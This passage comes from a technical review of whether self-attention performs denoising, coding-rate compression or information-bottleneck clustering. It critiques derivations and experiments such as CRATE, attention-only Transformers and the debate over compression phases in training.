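which is linear attention. With clean vectors at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, unit variance and a noise variance of 0.25, the noisy vector $(1.0,\,0.5)$ again becomes $(0.8,\,0)$. Here the layer found the axis from the other tokens.

They trained single layers on eight-dimensional subspaces of a 16-dimensional space, with $\sigma_0^2=2$, $\sigma^2=1$ and 500 clean vectors in each prompt. The smallest possible mean squared error is 5.33, and the trained layers came close to it. Leaving the noisy vector unchanged gives an error of 16. Given enough clean vectors, a trained layer also denoised vectors from subspaces of other dimensions, though slightly less accurately.

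Although the formula contains no softmax, a softmax layer did about as well as a linear one by making the scores small and the values large. The exponential is nearly linear for small scores, so the softmax acts like linear attention plus a multiple of the average token, and that average is close to zero here. In the two-vector example, multiplying the scores by 0.1 and the values by 8 gives $(0.797,\,0)$.

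For other data the softmax is exactly what the theory requires. Suppose the clean vectors all have the same length. Under Gaussian noise, the likelihood that $z$ came from $c_t$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|z-c_t\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Expanding the square leaves only one factor that differs between candidates, $\exp(c_t^\top z/\sigma^2)$. The average of the candidates, weighted by likelihood, is therefore

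$$\hat c=\sum_{t=1}^L c_t\,\frac{\exp(c_t^\top z/\sigma^2)}{\sum_{r=1}^L\exp(c_r^\top z/\sigma^2)} .$$

Smart and colleagues prove that this converges to the best estimate as $L$ grows, for any distribution on a sphere around the origin. This is a better justification of softmax attention than CRATE's, because the exponential comes from the noise model and the equal lengths come from normalisation, which real Transformers have. It also explains the scale of the scores, which is the inverse of the noise variance.

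The trained weights match this scale only roughly. For vectors in tight clusters with a noise variance of 0.1, the formula gives a score multiple of 10, or about 8.3 after correcting for the width of the clusters, but the trained value was 5.1. This mismatch barely increased the error. A wide range of score and value multiples works almost equally well, so good performance on this task is weak evidence for any exact value of the weights.

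A larger difference between this task and a Transformer layer is that, in the layer, every token is noisy and all tokens are updated at once. Attention can still remove noise under these conditions. If the other tokens in the example had the same noise as $z$, linear attention over many of them would return about $(1.0,\,0.1)$, which still removes four-fifths of the noise in the second coordinate.

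### A compression step that projects

Yu and colleagues connect denoising with the subspace coding rate $R^c$ through a theorem about its exact gradient. In the informal version, the negative gradient points from each slightly noisy token to the nearest subspace. The formal version has these assumptions:

- The $K$ subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the space, so $Kp=d$.
- Each token chooses its subspace at random, independently of the others, and has Gaussian coefficients, Gaussian noise and a length of about 1.
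- The dimension $d$ exceeds the number of tokens $n$ by a constant factor, and each subspace receives a fair share of the tokens.
- The noise is small compared with $1/\beta$, where $\beta=p/(n\varepsilon^2)$ as before.

With high probability, a gradient step of size $1/\beta$ then multiplies the clean part of every token by about $\beta/(1+\beta)$ and removes most of the noise that lies in other subspaces. Most of the noise inside the token's own subspace remains, because it looks just like signal.

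For a single token at $(1,\,0.1)$, with the two axes as subspaces and $\beta=10$, the gradient is $(0.909,\,0.909)$, and a step of size 0.1 moves the token to $(0.909,\,0.009)$. The noise falls by 91 per cent and the signal by 9 per cent. But the step runs diagonally towards the origin, and with less noise it would point almost entirely along the first axis, so the informal version is right only if we ignore the shrinking of the signal. According to Yu and colleagues, a step on the full rate reduction would avoid the shrinking but take too much computation.

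Adding a second token at $(0,1)$ removes the benefit. The first token now moves to $(0.909,\,0.091)$, so its noise is still a tenth of its signal. The second token lies in the direction of the first token's noise, and $R^c$ penalises spread much less in a direction that tokens already occupy. This is why the theorem needs more dimensions than tokens. CRATE-Base has 196 tokens in 768 dimensions, or about 16 tokens for each 64-dimensional subspace. Even under the theorem's model, about a quarter of the noise in the other subspaces would remain after an exact step.

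CRATE's attention block only approximates the exact step, and the approximation is poor where the theorem applies. For the single token at $(1,\,0.1)$, the two-term series gives $(10,\,0.01)$, whereas the exact step gives $(0.909,\,0.009)$. The noise shrinks relative to the signal, but the token becomes ten times as long. The theorem also assumes independent tokens, for which the best denoiser would ignore the other tokens. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a working CRATE has to capture correlations between tokens, and they expect the result to extend to correlated tokens that remain well spread within their subspaces.

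### Running the encoder backwards

The link with diffusion suggested a way to build a decoder, a network that turns the final tokens back into an image. The deterministic denoising process runs in either direction, and in reverse it moves tokens away from the subspaces. Yu and colleagues therefore undo the two blocks of each encoder layer in the opposite order:

$$\tilde Z^{\ell+1/2}=E\,\tilde Z^{\ell},\qquad \tilde Z^{\ell+1}=\tilde Z^{\ell+1/2}-\mathrm{Attn}\big(\tilde Z^{\ell+1/2}\big).$$

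The matrix $E$ reverses the sparse-coding block, and the minus sign reverses attention. Since the encoder assumes that the dictionary $D$ times the code reproduces the old token, $D$ is the natural choice for $E$. Yu and colleagues suggest the transpose of $D$, but in practice they train $E$ and the decoder's subspaces as free parameters.

The decoder inverts the encoder only approximately. No matrix can restore the negative entries that the ReLU has set to zero. Subtracting attention also does not exactly undo adding it, because the decoder computes its attention from tokens that have already changed. For example, if there is only one token, its subspaces fill the space and the attention output is scaled by $\kappa$, then the encoder multiplies the token by $1+\kappa$ and the decoder multiplies the result by $1-\kappa$. The output is $1-\kappa^2$ times the original token, which is 99 per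 cent of it for $\kappa=0.1$ and zero for $\kappa=1$.

The sign objection to CRATE applies in reverse to the decoder. The decoder should raise $R^c$, but it subtracts the attention output, which is the update Hu and colleagues proposed for lowering $R^c$. As in the encoder, whether $R^c$ rises or falls depends on whether one measures it before or after normalisation.

Yu and colleagues tested the pair as a masked autoencoder, CRATE-MAE, which receives an image with a large share of its patches hidden (75 per cent in their illustrations) and learns to reconstruct the whole picture. On new images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CRATE-MAE-Base had a reconstruction loss of 0.303. An ordinary masked autoencoder with the same width and number of encoder layers had a loss of 0.267, but used more than three times as many parameters.

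They then trained both kinds of encoder further to classify images from four smaller datasets. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | CRATE-MAE-Base (44.6M parameters) | Ordinary, Small (47.6M) | Ordinary, Base (143.8M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 96.8 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR100 | 80.3 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 78.5 | 84.2 | 92.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 76.7 | 81.7 | 90.3 |

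CRATE scored 0.8 to 5.7 points lower than the ordinary model with about the same number of parameters. With the encoder fixed and only a linear classifier trained on its output, CRATE did slightly better than the small ordinary model on CIFAR10 and worse on the other three datasets. On Oxford Pets, CRATE scored 46.2 per cent in this test, and the large ordinary model scored 80.1 per cent.

These results show that the reversed architecture can learn to reconstruct images, but they provide little evidence about the theorem, because filling in missing patches is a different problem from removing slight Gaussian noise. The input contains no trace of a hidden patch's content, so the network has to infer it from the visible patches, using the correlations that the theorem excludes. A comparison with a decoder that adds its attention output would have tested the derivation more directly.

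### A network with attention alone

If attention does the denoising, a network might manage without feed-forward blocks. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, kept only attention and the residual connection:

$$Z^{\ell+1}=Z^\ell+\eta\sum_{k=1}^K U_kU_k^\top Z^\ell\,\varphi\big((Z^\ell)^\top U_kU_k^\top Z^\ell\big).$$

The tied weights are those of CRATE, and $\varphi$ is a softmax or a similar function. The theory assumes that a token from subspace $k$ has standard normal coefficients in that subspace and Gaussian noise only in the other subspaces, with standard deviation $\delta$ in each. It also assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular to one another, contain equally many tokens and stay the same from layer to layer.

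In the theorem, $\varphi$ is a softmax followed by a threshold that sets every weight above $\tau$ to $\tau$ and every other weight to zero, where $\tau$ can be anywhere between ½ and almost 1. The signal-to-noise ratio of a group of tokens is the size of their component in the correct subspace divided by the size of the rest. Wang and colleagues prove that if $p$ is large enough compared with $\log n$ and $\delta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n/p}$, each layer multiplies this ratio by $1+\eta\tau$ with high probability. For $\eta=0.5$ and $\tau=0.6$ the factor is 1.3, so ten layers improve the ratio about 14-fold. In simulations with $\delta=0.2$ and $\delta=0.5$, the ratio rose with depth as they predicted.

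In the proof, a token gives itself nearly all the weight in the head for its own subspace, because its inner product with itself is about $p$, far larger than its inner products with other tokens. In every other head, no weight exceeds ½, so the threshold sets them all to zero. Each layer therefore adds to the token a multiple of its own projection onto the correct subspace. The signal grows, the noise stays the same size, and no token takes in content from another. Other tokens matter only because they reduce the weight that a token gives itself in the wrong heads. In effect, the thresholded softmax over tokens identifies each token's subspace, which is the role of the softmax over subspaces in the best denoiser.

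The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on images and text use a plain softmax, which the theorem does not cover. This probably matters little within their model, because with weak noise and many tokens, each wrong head returns only about $1/K$ of the token's noise in its subspace. The noise therefore grows much more slowly than the signal.

The required dimension is a more serious limitation. The proof requires $p\ge64(\sqrt{\log n}+1)^2$, which is about 845 for a text of 1,024 tokens. The smaller of their two language models with tied weights has only 64 dimensions per head (16 heads and token vectors of length 1,024). The simulations suggest that the bound is stricter than necessary, but trained heads also differ from the model in a more basic way because they exchange information between tokens. A language model whose tokens attended only to themselves could not use the context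 to predict the next word.

The theorem also shows that denoising can occur without compression. Because the signal grows while the noise stays the same, $R^c$ rises at every layer even as the tokens become cleaner. $R^c$ can fall only if normalisation restores their lengths. For example, with $\beta=1$ and the two axes as subspaces, a token at $(1,\,0.5)$ rescaled to length 1 has an $R^c$ of 0.385, compared with 0.347 for a clean token of the same length.

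## The information bottleneck and the grouping of tokens

The coding rate measures how much room the tokens take up, whatever they will be used for, while the information bottleneck takes their use into account. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how short a description of a signal can be if it has to keep what the signal reveals about a second variable. A transcript of a speech, for example, is far shorter than the recording but keeps the words. When descriptions have to be short, different inputs must share the same one, so the method groups inputs. This grouping is the basis for comparing the method with attention.

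### The objective and its iteration

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the target and $C$ a code that depends on the input through probabilities $q(c\mid x)$. The objective to minimise is

$$I(X;C)-\beta\,I(C;Y).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the balance between compressing the input and predicting the target. At $\beta=0$ all inputs can share one code. As $\beta$ grows, the code preserves finer differences between inputs. The code depends on $Y$ only through $X$, so $I(C;Y)$ can't exceed $I(X;C)$. For $\beta\le1$ the objective is therefore never negative, and a code independent of the input already reaches zero, as *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out.

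Setting the derivative to zero gives three equations that the best code must satisfy together:

$$q(c\mid x)=\frac{q(c)\,e^{-\beta D(x,c)}}{\sum_r q(r)\,e^{-\beta D(x,r)}},\qquad q(c)=\sum_x p(x)\,q(c\mid x),\qquad q(y\mid c)=\frac1{q(c)}\sum_x p(y\mid x)\,q(c\mid x)\,p(x).$$

Here $D(x,c)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid c)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if input $x$ and code $c$ predict the same targets and grows as their predictions become more different. The first equation is a softmax over codes, so it is a soft clustering of the inputs with the codes as clusters. For each input, the weights on the codes sum to one, and most of the weight goes to codes whose predictions match the input's.

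The algorithm applies the three equations in turn. The third update in the original paper sums over the wrong variable; *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) gives the correct update. Tishby and colleagues proved that every update lowers the same function or leaves it unchanged, so the iteration converges, though the result can depend on the starting point.

Suppose the target is "yes" with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for four equally likely inputs, and two clusters start with "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta=5$, the first input has a weight of 0.84 on the first cluster, and the clusters move to 0.72 and 0.28, then 0.82 and 0.18, then 0.85 and 0.15. The first two inputs end up almost entirely in one cluster and the last two in the other. With $\beta=1$, the clusters move closer together, to 0.55 and 0.45, and the gap roughly halves in every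 round until they merge and the code carries no information.

### Clustering points in space

To cluster vectors in this way, we have to choose an input and a target. Strouse and Schwab (2017), in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, use a data point's index $i$ as the input and its location as the target. We can then predict a point's approximate location from a good cluster label. If each point has one exact location, however, the distributions of two points at different locations do not overlap, so nearby points are treated as being as different as distant ones. Strouse and Schwab therefore blur each point into a small Gaussian of width $s$.

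They also found that an earlier paper, by Still, Bialek and Bottou, had omitted the blur and reached a connection with k-means, a standard clustering method, only through algebraic errors. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cites that earlier paper for the claim that the bottleneck promotes clustered codes, but uses the blur in its own proof.

### Self-attention as a clustering step

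Zhou and colleagues wanted to explain why vision Transformers cope well with corrupted images. They treat each token $X$ as a noisy copy of a clean code $X'$ and look for a representation $Z$ that minimises $I(X;Z)-I(Z;X')$. (This formula is correct, but their introduction reverses the trade-off, with information about the target minimised and information about the input maximised.) They state as a proposition that, "under mild assumptions", one step of the iteration for this objective is self-attention.

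The proof takes over Strouse and Schwab's set-up, with $n$ tokens at locations $x_i$ and clusters $c$. It replaces the distribution of locations in each cluster with a single Gaussian, with centre $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. For a very small blur, the divergence between token $i$ and cluster $c$ is then

$$\tfrac12(\mu_c-x_i)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(\mu_c-x_i)+\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c$$

plus terms that are the same for every cluster. Next, all the clusters share one covariance $\Sigma$, and the centres are scaled so that $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c=1$. After expanding the square, only the inner product of centre and token differs between clusters. The new centre is a weighted sum of the tokens:

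$$z_c=\frac{\log(n_c/n)}{n\det\Sigma}\,\sum_{i}w_{ci}\,x_i,\qquad w_{ci}=\frac{e^{2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i}}{\sum_{r}e^{2\mu_r^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i}},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of tokens in cluster $c$. In Zhou and colleagues' reading, the keys are the old centres $\mu_c$, which a learned matrix computes from the tokens. The queries are $\Sigma^{-1}x_i$, the values are the tokens times a constant, and the outputs are the new centres.

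### How mild are the assumptions?

The proof leaves out the clean code $X'$. The stated objective is to preserve information about $X'$, but the clusters in the proof preserve information about the observed location $x_i$, including its noise. Averaging tokens may still remove noise, but the objective in the proof does not reward this. The value of $\beta$ also changes. The stated objective has $\beta=1$, for which a representation that discards everything is already optimal. The final formula corresponds to $\beta=2$, since it has no factor of ½ in the exponent and uses $\det\Sigma$ instead of its square root.

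Modelling each cluster as a single Gaussian is the strongest of the assumptions, because it alone makes the update depend on distances between tokens. In the original iteration, a cluster's distribution is instead a mixture of its blurred tokens. If the blur is so small that they do not overlap, the divergence between a token and a cluster depends only on the token's share of the cluster. With $\beta=2$ and two clusters of equal size, a token's memberships of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 wherever the other tokens are. Strouse and Schwab make a similar comparison with Gaussian clusters, but for unlimited data, where many points fall within each blur width. Self-attention, by contrast, has as many centres as tokens, so a cluster contains one token on average.

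### Which index the softmax sums over

In the bottleneck formula, the denominator sums over clusters, so each token's weights across the centres add up to one, and a larger weight for one centre leaves less for the others. In ordinary attention, the weights for each output add up to one across the tokens being attended to, so the trade-off is between those tokens instead. Zhou and colleagues' matrix form looks exactly like attention, but it would need the transpose of the softmax matrix to agree with their own formula.

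Suppose three tokens are at $(1,0)$ and one is at $(0,1)$, the centres start at the tokens, and $\Sigma$ is the identity. The table gives the outputs for the two kinds of token.

| Update | Output for $(1,0)$ | Output for $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, same scores | (0.96, 0.04) | (0.29, 0.71) |
| Bottleneck, correct weighted means | (0.91, 0.09) | (0.15, 0.85) |
| Formula as printed | (−0.33, −0.03) | (−0.04, −0.25) |

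Under ordinary attention, the lone token moves almost twice as far towards the majority as in the bottleneck version. This is because the three majority tokens count fully in the lone token's average, whereas in the bottleneck version most of their weight has already been assigned to their own centres.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, repeat the derivation for graph networks, in which each node attends to its neighbours. They derive the formula with a sum over clusters, then "rewrite the subscripts appropriately" to get a sum over neighbours. This step needs an argument. It would be harmless if the rows and columns of the weight matrix all summed to one, which Sander and colleagues found is nearly true of trained attention matrices, and if the tokens had equal lengths under $\Sigma^{-1}$. The second condition is needed because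 the term that depends on a token's own length cancels only in a sum over clusters.

### The negative factor

The factor $\log(n_c/n)$ makes the last row of the table point the wrong way. It is never positive, because the number of tokens in a cluster, $n_c$, cannot exceed the total, $n$. For 196 clusters of equal size it is $-5.3$, and a cluster that contained every token would have an output of zero.

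The factor seems to mix two algorithms. In the bottleneck iteration, the cluster's share $q(c)$ multiplies the exponential inside the softmax, and it cancels if all the clusters are equally large. Strouse and Schwab mostly use a deterministic variant, which assigns each point to the cluster with the highest score, $\log q(c)-\beta D$. Zhou and colleagues put the logarithm where the share belongs and leave it out of the denominator. They also divide by the number of tokens when they should divide by the cluster's total weight, which makes the centres too short.

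A trained network can repair both faults, since a learned value matrix can change the sign and normalisation can restore the length. But this value matrix is not derived either. In the proof, the values are the tokens multiplied by a number, and the last line of the appendix replaces that number with a learned matrix $W_V$. The output is then no longer an average of tokens, so it need not be a cluster centre in the space where the clustering took place. The derivation also omits the residual connection and the feed-forward block. Zhou and colleagues regard each head as a separate bottleneck and describe the feed-forward block as combining the heads.

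The bottleneck algorithm clusters the same data in every round and updates only the centres. In a Transformer, the outputs of one layer are both the data and the source of the centres for the next, so stacking layers does not repeat the algorithm's iteration, and Tishby and colleagues' convergence proof does not apply. The same problem arose for the Hopfield energy when its stored patterns changed.

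This leaves the looser claim that self-attention resembles a step of soft clustering. Yang and colleagues' pairwise energy leads to the same conclusion without mutual information and with the softmax over the correct index. *Attention-based clustering* (Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion, 2025) proves that simplified linear heads can learn the centres of two clusters. *Learning Informative Attention Weights for Person Re-Identification* (2025) nevertheless cites the stronger claim as demonstrated.

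### Eigenvalues and noise

Zhou and colleagues also compared three trained networks: ViT-S, a small vision Transformer; ResNet-50, a convolutional network; and FAN-S, their own Transformer, which adds attention over the channels (the $d$ entries of the token vectors). At each block of the two Transformers, they estimated the number of clusters by counting how many eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between tokens exceeded a threshold. They also fed Gaussian noise into all three networks and tracked its normalised size from block to block.

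In ViT-S, the number of large eigenvalues and the size of the noise both fell steeply over the middle blocks, and this pattern was clearer in FAN-S. In ResNet-50, the noise shrank mainly where the network lowers the image resolution, levelled off in between, and fell less overall than in the Transformers.

These results do not measure the bottleneck, because neither of its two information terms was estimated. The noise curves are evidence only about forgetting, and a network that mapped every image to zero would remove all the noise along with all information about the image. Averaging also reduces independent noise, whatever its purpose. The mean of 16 tokens has a quarter of the noise of one token, and this effect may be why ResNet-50 improves where it pools neighbouring positions.

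The eigenvalue count is an indirect measure even of grouping. Tokens at $v$ and $-v$ form two clusters but give one large eigenvalue, while tokens spread evenly around a circle form no clusters but give two large eigenvalues. A falling count shows that the tokens are concentrating in fewer directions, which is equally consistent with the information bottleneck, the pairwise energy and the subspace coding rate.

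The link to robustness is based on comparisons of accuracy. With the same training recipe, ViT-S and ResNet-50 had similar accuracy on clean ImageNet images (79.9 and 80.2 per cent), but ViT-S was more accurate on corrupted ones (58.0 against 52.1 per cent). But attention isn't necessary for this robustness, since ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, reached 59.1 per cent on the corrupted images. Zhou and colleagues reply that ConvNeXt-T has about a third more parameters than a comparable Transformer and loses a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy when images are corrupted.

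FAN-S improved on both, though the design of its best version draws little on the theory. With softmax attention over channels, it scored 61.7 per cent on corrupted images. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which scales each channel separately and so removes competition between channels, raised the score to 64.6 per cent. Guo and colleagues' results have a similar limitation. Graph networks with attention did better than networks with fixed averaging on 10 of 11 datasets whose test data differed from the training data. This supports the use of attention but does not test their explanation of it.

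### Objects in CRATE's attention maps

Better evidence of grouping comes from CRATE, whose objective favours compact groups of tokens. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to name the object in a picture also learns which patches belong to the object. Earlier work had found such segmentation in vision Transformers trained with DINO, an elaborate method that uses no labels, but not in those trained on ordinary classification. Yu's team trained CRATE and ViT models on classification with the same data, optimisers and number of iterations.

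Their main test uses the class token, an extra token from which the network predicts the label. They turned the attention between this token and the image patches in the next-to-last layer into a mask, then compared the mask with a human outline of the object. The score is the area the two share divided by the area that either covers, averaged and multiplied by 100. They picked the best head for each kind of network separately.

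| Model (8-by-8-pixel patches) | Training | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE, Small | classification | 23.9 |
| CRATE, Base | classification | 23.6 |
| ViT, Small | classification | 14.1 |
| ViT, Base | classification | 19.2 |
| ViT, Small | DINO | 27.0 |
| ViT, Base | DINO | 27.3 |

CRATE comes much closer to DINO than ViT does under the same training. But its lead over ViT shrinks from 9.8 points for the small models to 4.4 for the larger ones, because ViT's score improved with size and CRATE's did not.

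Part of the lead may come from how easy the attention maps are to read. With tied weights, a high attention score means two tokens have similar projections in that head, and the head averages those same projections. An ordinary head has separate query and key matrices, so it can match tokens that are useful to each other but not alike. Its map therefore might not outline an object, even if its token vectors form groups.

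A further test partly addresses this by using the token representations. MaskCut, an existing method that needs no human annotations, finds and outlines objects from them. On COCO photographs, the average precision of its outlines, out of 100, was 1.0 for CRATE-Base, 0.4 for ViT-Base and 1.8 for ViT-Base with DINO. CRATE again lies between the other two, but all the scores are very low. CRATE's score rose over the last six layers, as expected if each layer continued the grouping, while ViT's rose only slightly.

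Yu and colleagues then swapped the blocks of the small model one at a time. The table gives the overlap score and MaskCut's average precision for locating objects alone.

| Attention | Second block | Overlap score | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | sparse coding | 23.9 | 0.8 |
| CRATE | ordinary feed-forward | 22.0 | 0.2 |
| ordinary | sparse coding | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| ordinary | ordinary feed-forward | 14.1 | 0.0 |

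Tied attention alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9.8 points gained in the attention maps. The network needed both of CRATE's blocks to locate objects from the token vectors. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' measurements, this experiment intervenes on the layer's design and links it to grouping. It does not link grouping to the objective, because it changed the form of the blocks without measuring whether the coding rate fell more in the networks that segmented better. The pairwise energy could also explain the effect of tied weights on grouping, without reference to coding rates.

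Individual heads also seemed to specialise. One attended to the legs of various animals, and others to the body, the face or the ears. Yu and colleagues selected these few heads by eye, so the examples don't show how common such heads are.

### Adding a bottleneck to attention

A group at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland took the opposite course to Zhou and colleagues. Instead of looking for a bottleneck in attention, they built one in. Their starting point is an exact identity from Henderson and Fehr (2022), in *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*. Let a query $u$ attend to vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$. Suppose that $u$ is a noisy copy of one of them, with noise variance $\sqrt p$ in every entry, and that before seeing $u$ we give $z_i$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\|z_i\|^2/2\sqrt p)$. After seeing $u$, the probability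 of $z_i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\|z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt p}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|u-z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt p}\Big)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\frac{u^\top z_i}{\sqrt p}\Big).$$

These are the attention weights, so the output of attention is the best estimate of the clean vector. The softmax correctly runs over the vectors that the query reads. Unlike the similar formula from Smart and colleagues, this one doesn't require vectors of equal length. But it starts from the odd assumption that longer vectors are exponentially more likely. With $p=64$, a vector of squared length 64 starts out 7.4 times as likely as one of squared length 32.

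Henderson and Fehr add an information bottleneck to this denoising by making the vectors uncertain. Each token now supplies the mean and variance of a Gaussian, along with a pseudo-count that sets the Gaussian's weight in a mixture. During training, attention uses random samples from this mixture, and two penalties limit how much information the samples can carry. One pulls each Gaussian towards a standard normal distribution that is the same for every input. The other pushes the total pseudo-count down until some tokens have a count of zero, which excludes them from attention. The method is called "nonparametric" because the number of vectors can vary in this way. Both penalties are part of the training loss, so they shape the model's weights, but no layer takes a descent step on them.

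Behjati, Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested whether this pressure produces groups. Their model reads English text one character at a time and restores deleted characters. It has six encoder layers, with the bottleneck in the last three and a stronger penalty in each higher layer. The lowest of these three layers kept about 99 per cent of its vectors, and the last kept about 35 per cent. In the last layer's attention map, neighbouring characters shared a vector, and the groups often coincided with words, although the training did not mark words as units.

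To measure this, they cut the attention maps into continuous segments and matched these with the real words. The bottleneck model had a precision of 85.2 per cent and a recall of 79.0 per cent, against 95.5 and 56.5 per cent for an ordinary Transformer trained to restore text equally well. The combined scores were 78.9 for the bottleneck model and 64.5 for the ordinary one. The ordinary model's high precision and low recall suggest that its segments usually lie inside a word but cover only part of it.

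The penalty also controls the size of the groups. As Behjati and colleagues increased it, the characters shared fewer vectors, until one vector represented the whole sentence. Beyond that point the representation carried no information. Raising the penalty therefore acts like lowering $\beta$ in the original objective. Words are one level of grouping among several, and they appear at a suitable strength of the penalty. The experiment is good evidence that limiting information makes tokens group, because changing the limit changed the groups. The ordinary Transformer's weaker result is also a reason to doubt that standard attention already contains such a bottleneck.

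The groups were somewhat useful for other tasks. When Behjati and colleagues trained a classifier on the final layer to sort scientific papers into subfields, its average score was 48.0 with the bottleneck and 45.1 without. The model with the bottleneck was also better at restoring text in which characters had been swapped, inserted or replaced, and its advantage grew as the text became more corrupted.

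Researchers have since added bottlenecks to other parts of Transformers. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) places one on the attention updates in a vision Transformer. The penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information that each update carries, so it shows where information flows. Under the strictest limits, only a small fraction of patches received much information from the others.

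El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, use the method to stop language models from reciting copyrighted books. They leave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B unchanged and insert a trained bottleneck layer between the last layer and the map that predicts the next token. To measure recitation, they give the model 60 tokens from a book and compute the probability that it continues with exactly the next 40. The bottleneck substantially reduced recitation, while scores on general benchmarks remained competitive.

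The measure is very sensitive, which complicates the explanation. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 reproduces 40 of them with probability 0.015, but at 0.8 per token the probability is 0.0001. A slight loss of confidence is therefore enough to suppress recitation, even if the layer has not specifically filtered out memorised detail. El Zein and colleagues also compared the bottleneck with an ordinary Transformer layer trained in the same position. Their bottleneck acts on the finished output of a frozen network, so its success does not depend on whether the layers below compress anything.

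## How much input information trained models discard

A network that follows the information bottleneck should discard information about the input that it does not need to predict its target. This could mean that the amount of information kept about the input decreases during training, or that it decreases from layer to layer. Neither claim follows from the derivation of attention as a clustering step, even if we accept its assumptions. That derivation describes a single layer with fixed weights, and its random variable is the index of a token within one input, whereas both claims concern whole inputs $X$ drawn from a dataset.

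Part of the layer-to-layer claim is a mathematical certainty. If each layer computes its state $T_\ell$ only from the previous state, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(X;T_1)\ge I(X;T_2)\ge I(X;T_3)\ge\dots$$

This holds even for random weights, so a fall in information alone is not evidence of a learned bottleneck. In a Transformer, the inequality applies to the whole matrix of tokens, not to each token separately. The last token's vector starts with information about that token and its position, and attention then adds information about earlier tokens, so the vector's information about the prompt can rise with depth.

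### Two phases in small networks

The dispute about training began with Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained networks with up to seven narrow layers to give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings. The neurons used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 bins and counted two states of a layer as the same if each neuron's output fell into the same bin in both states.

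Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the same two phases in 50 networks with different starting weights. For a few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of passes that followed, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to noise in training. After about 350 passes, the gradient's variation between batches of examples was larger than its average, so the weights mostly drifted at random. They believed this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. But when the networks trained on only 5 per cent of the strings, the second phase also removed information about the label.

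In 2018 Saxe and colleagues repeated the analysis with other activation functions and found no compression phase with ReLU. They attributed the earlier result to the flat ends of the tanh curve. Suppose two inputs reach a neuron as 0.5 and 0.75. With a weight of 1, the tanh outputs are 0.46 and 0.64, which fall into different bins. If training raises the weight to 4, the outputs become 0.96 and 0.995, which both fall into the last bin and so count as the same value in the estimate. With that weight, a ReLU would output 2 and 3, which are further apart than the original inputs. The weights in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks did grow significantly during training.

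Later experiments disagree on whether training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reports no clear large-scale compression phase, but finds smaller phases whose number seems to vary between layers. The estimation method can itself produce the two phases. *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (2025) reports fitting followed by compression in language models, but its training objective builds in this sequence by first rewarding information about the input and then gradually shifting the reward to information about the target.

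### Infinite or constant information

A more basic problem is that the quantity in dispute may not change at all. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network without randomness can encode its input in arbitrarily small differences between real numbers. If the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is, and the inputs are continuous, the mutual information is infinite. If there are finitely many inputs, it equals their entropy for almost all weights. For 4,096 equally likely strings this is 12 bits, before, during and after training. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimates did approach this constant. The fall that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured therefore came from the width of their bins. (A ReLU can truly lose information, since it maps all negative numbers to zero.)

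Adding noise to the hidden layers makes the mutual information finite, and it then measures roughly how many groups of inputs one can tell apart despite the noise. Suppose four inputs are equally likely. If their vectors are far apart compared with the noise, the layer has 2 bits of information about the input. If training moves the vectors into two tight pairs, 1 bit remains. Binning has a similar effect, and *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as a way of adding noise.

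Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks with such noise and developed an estimator with a proven error bound. The information fell during training in some cases, and whether or not it fell, its changes followed how tightly the vectors clustered. They also showed that the older binned estimates measure clustering in networks without noise. The two-phase experiments had therefore detected a real change in how the vectors were arranged, but not a strict loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that this compression may not be why networks work well on new data.

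### Language models during pretraining

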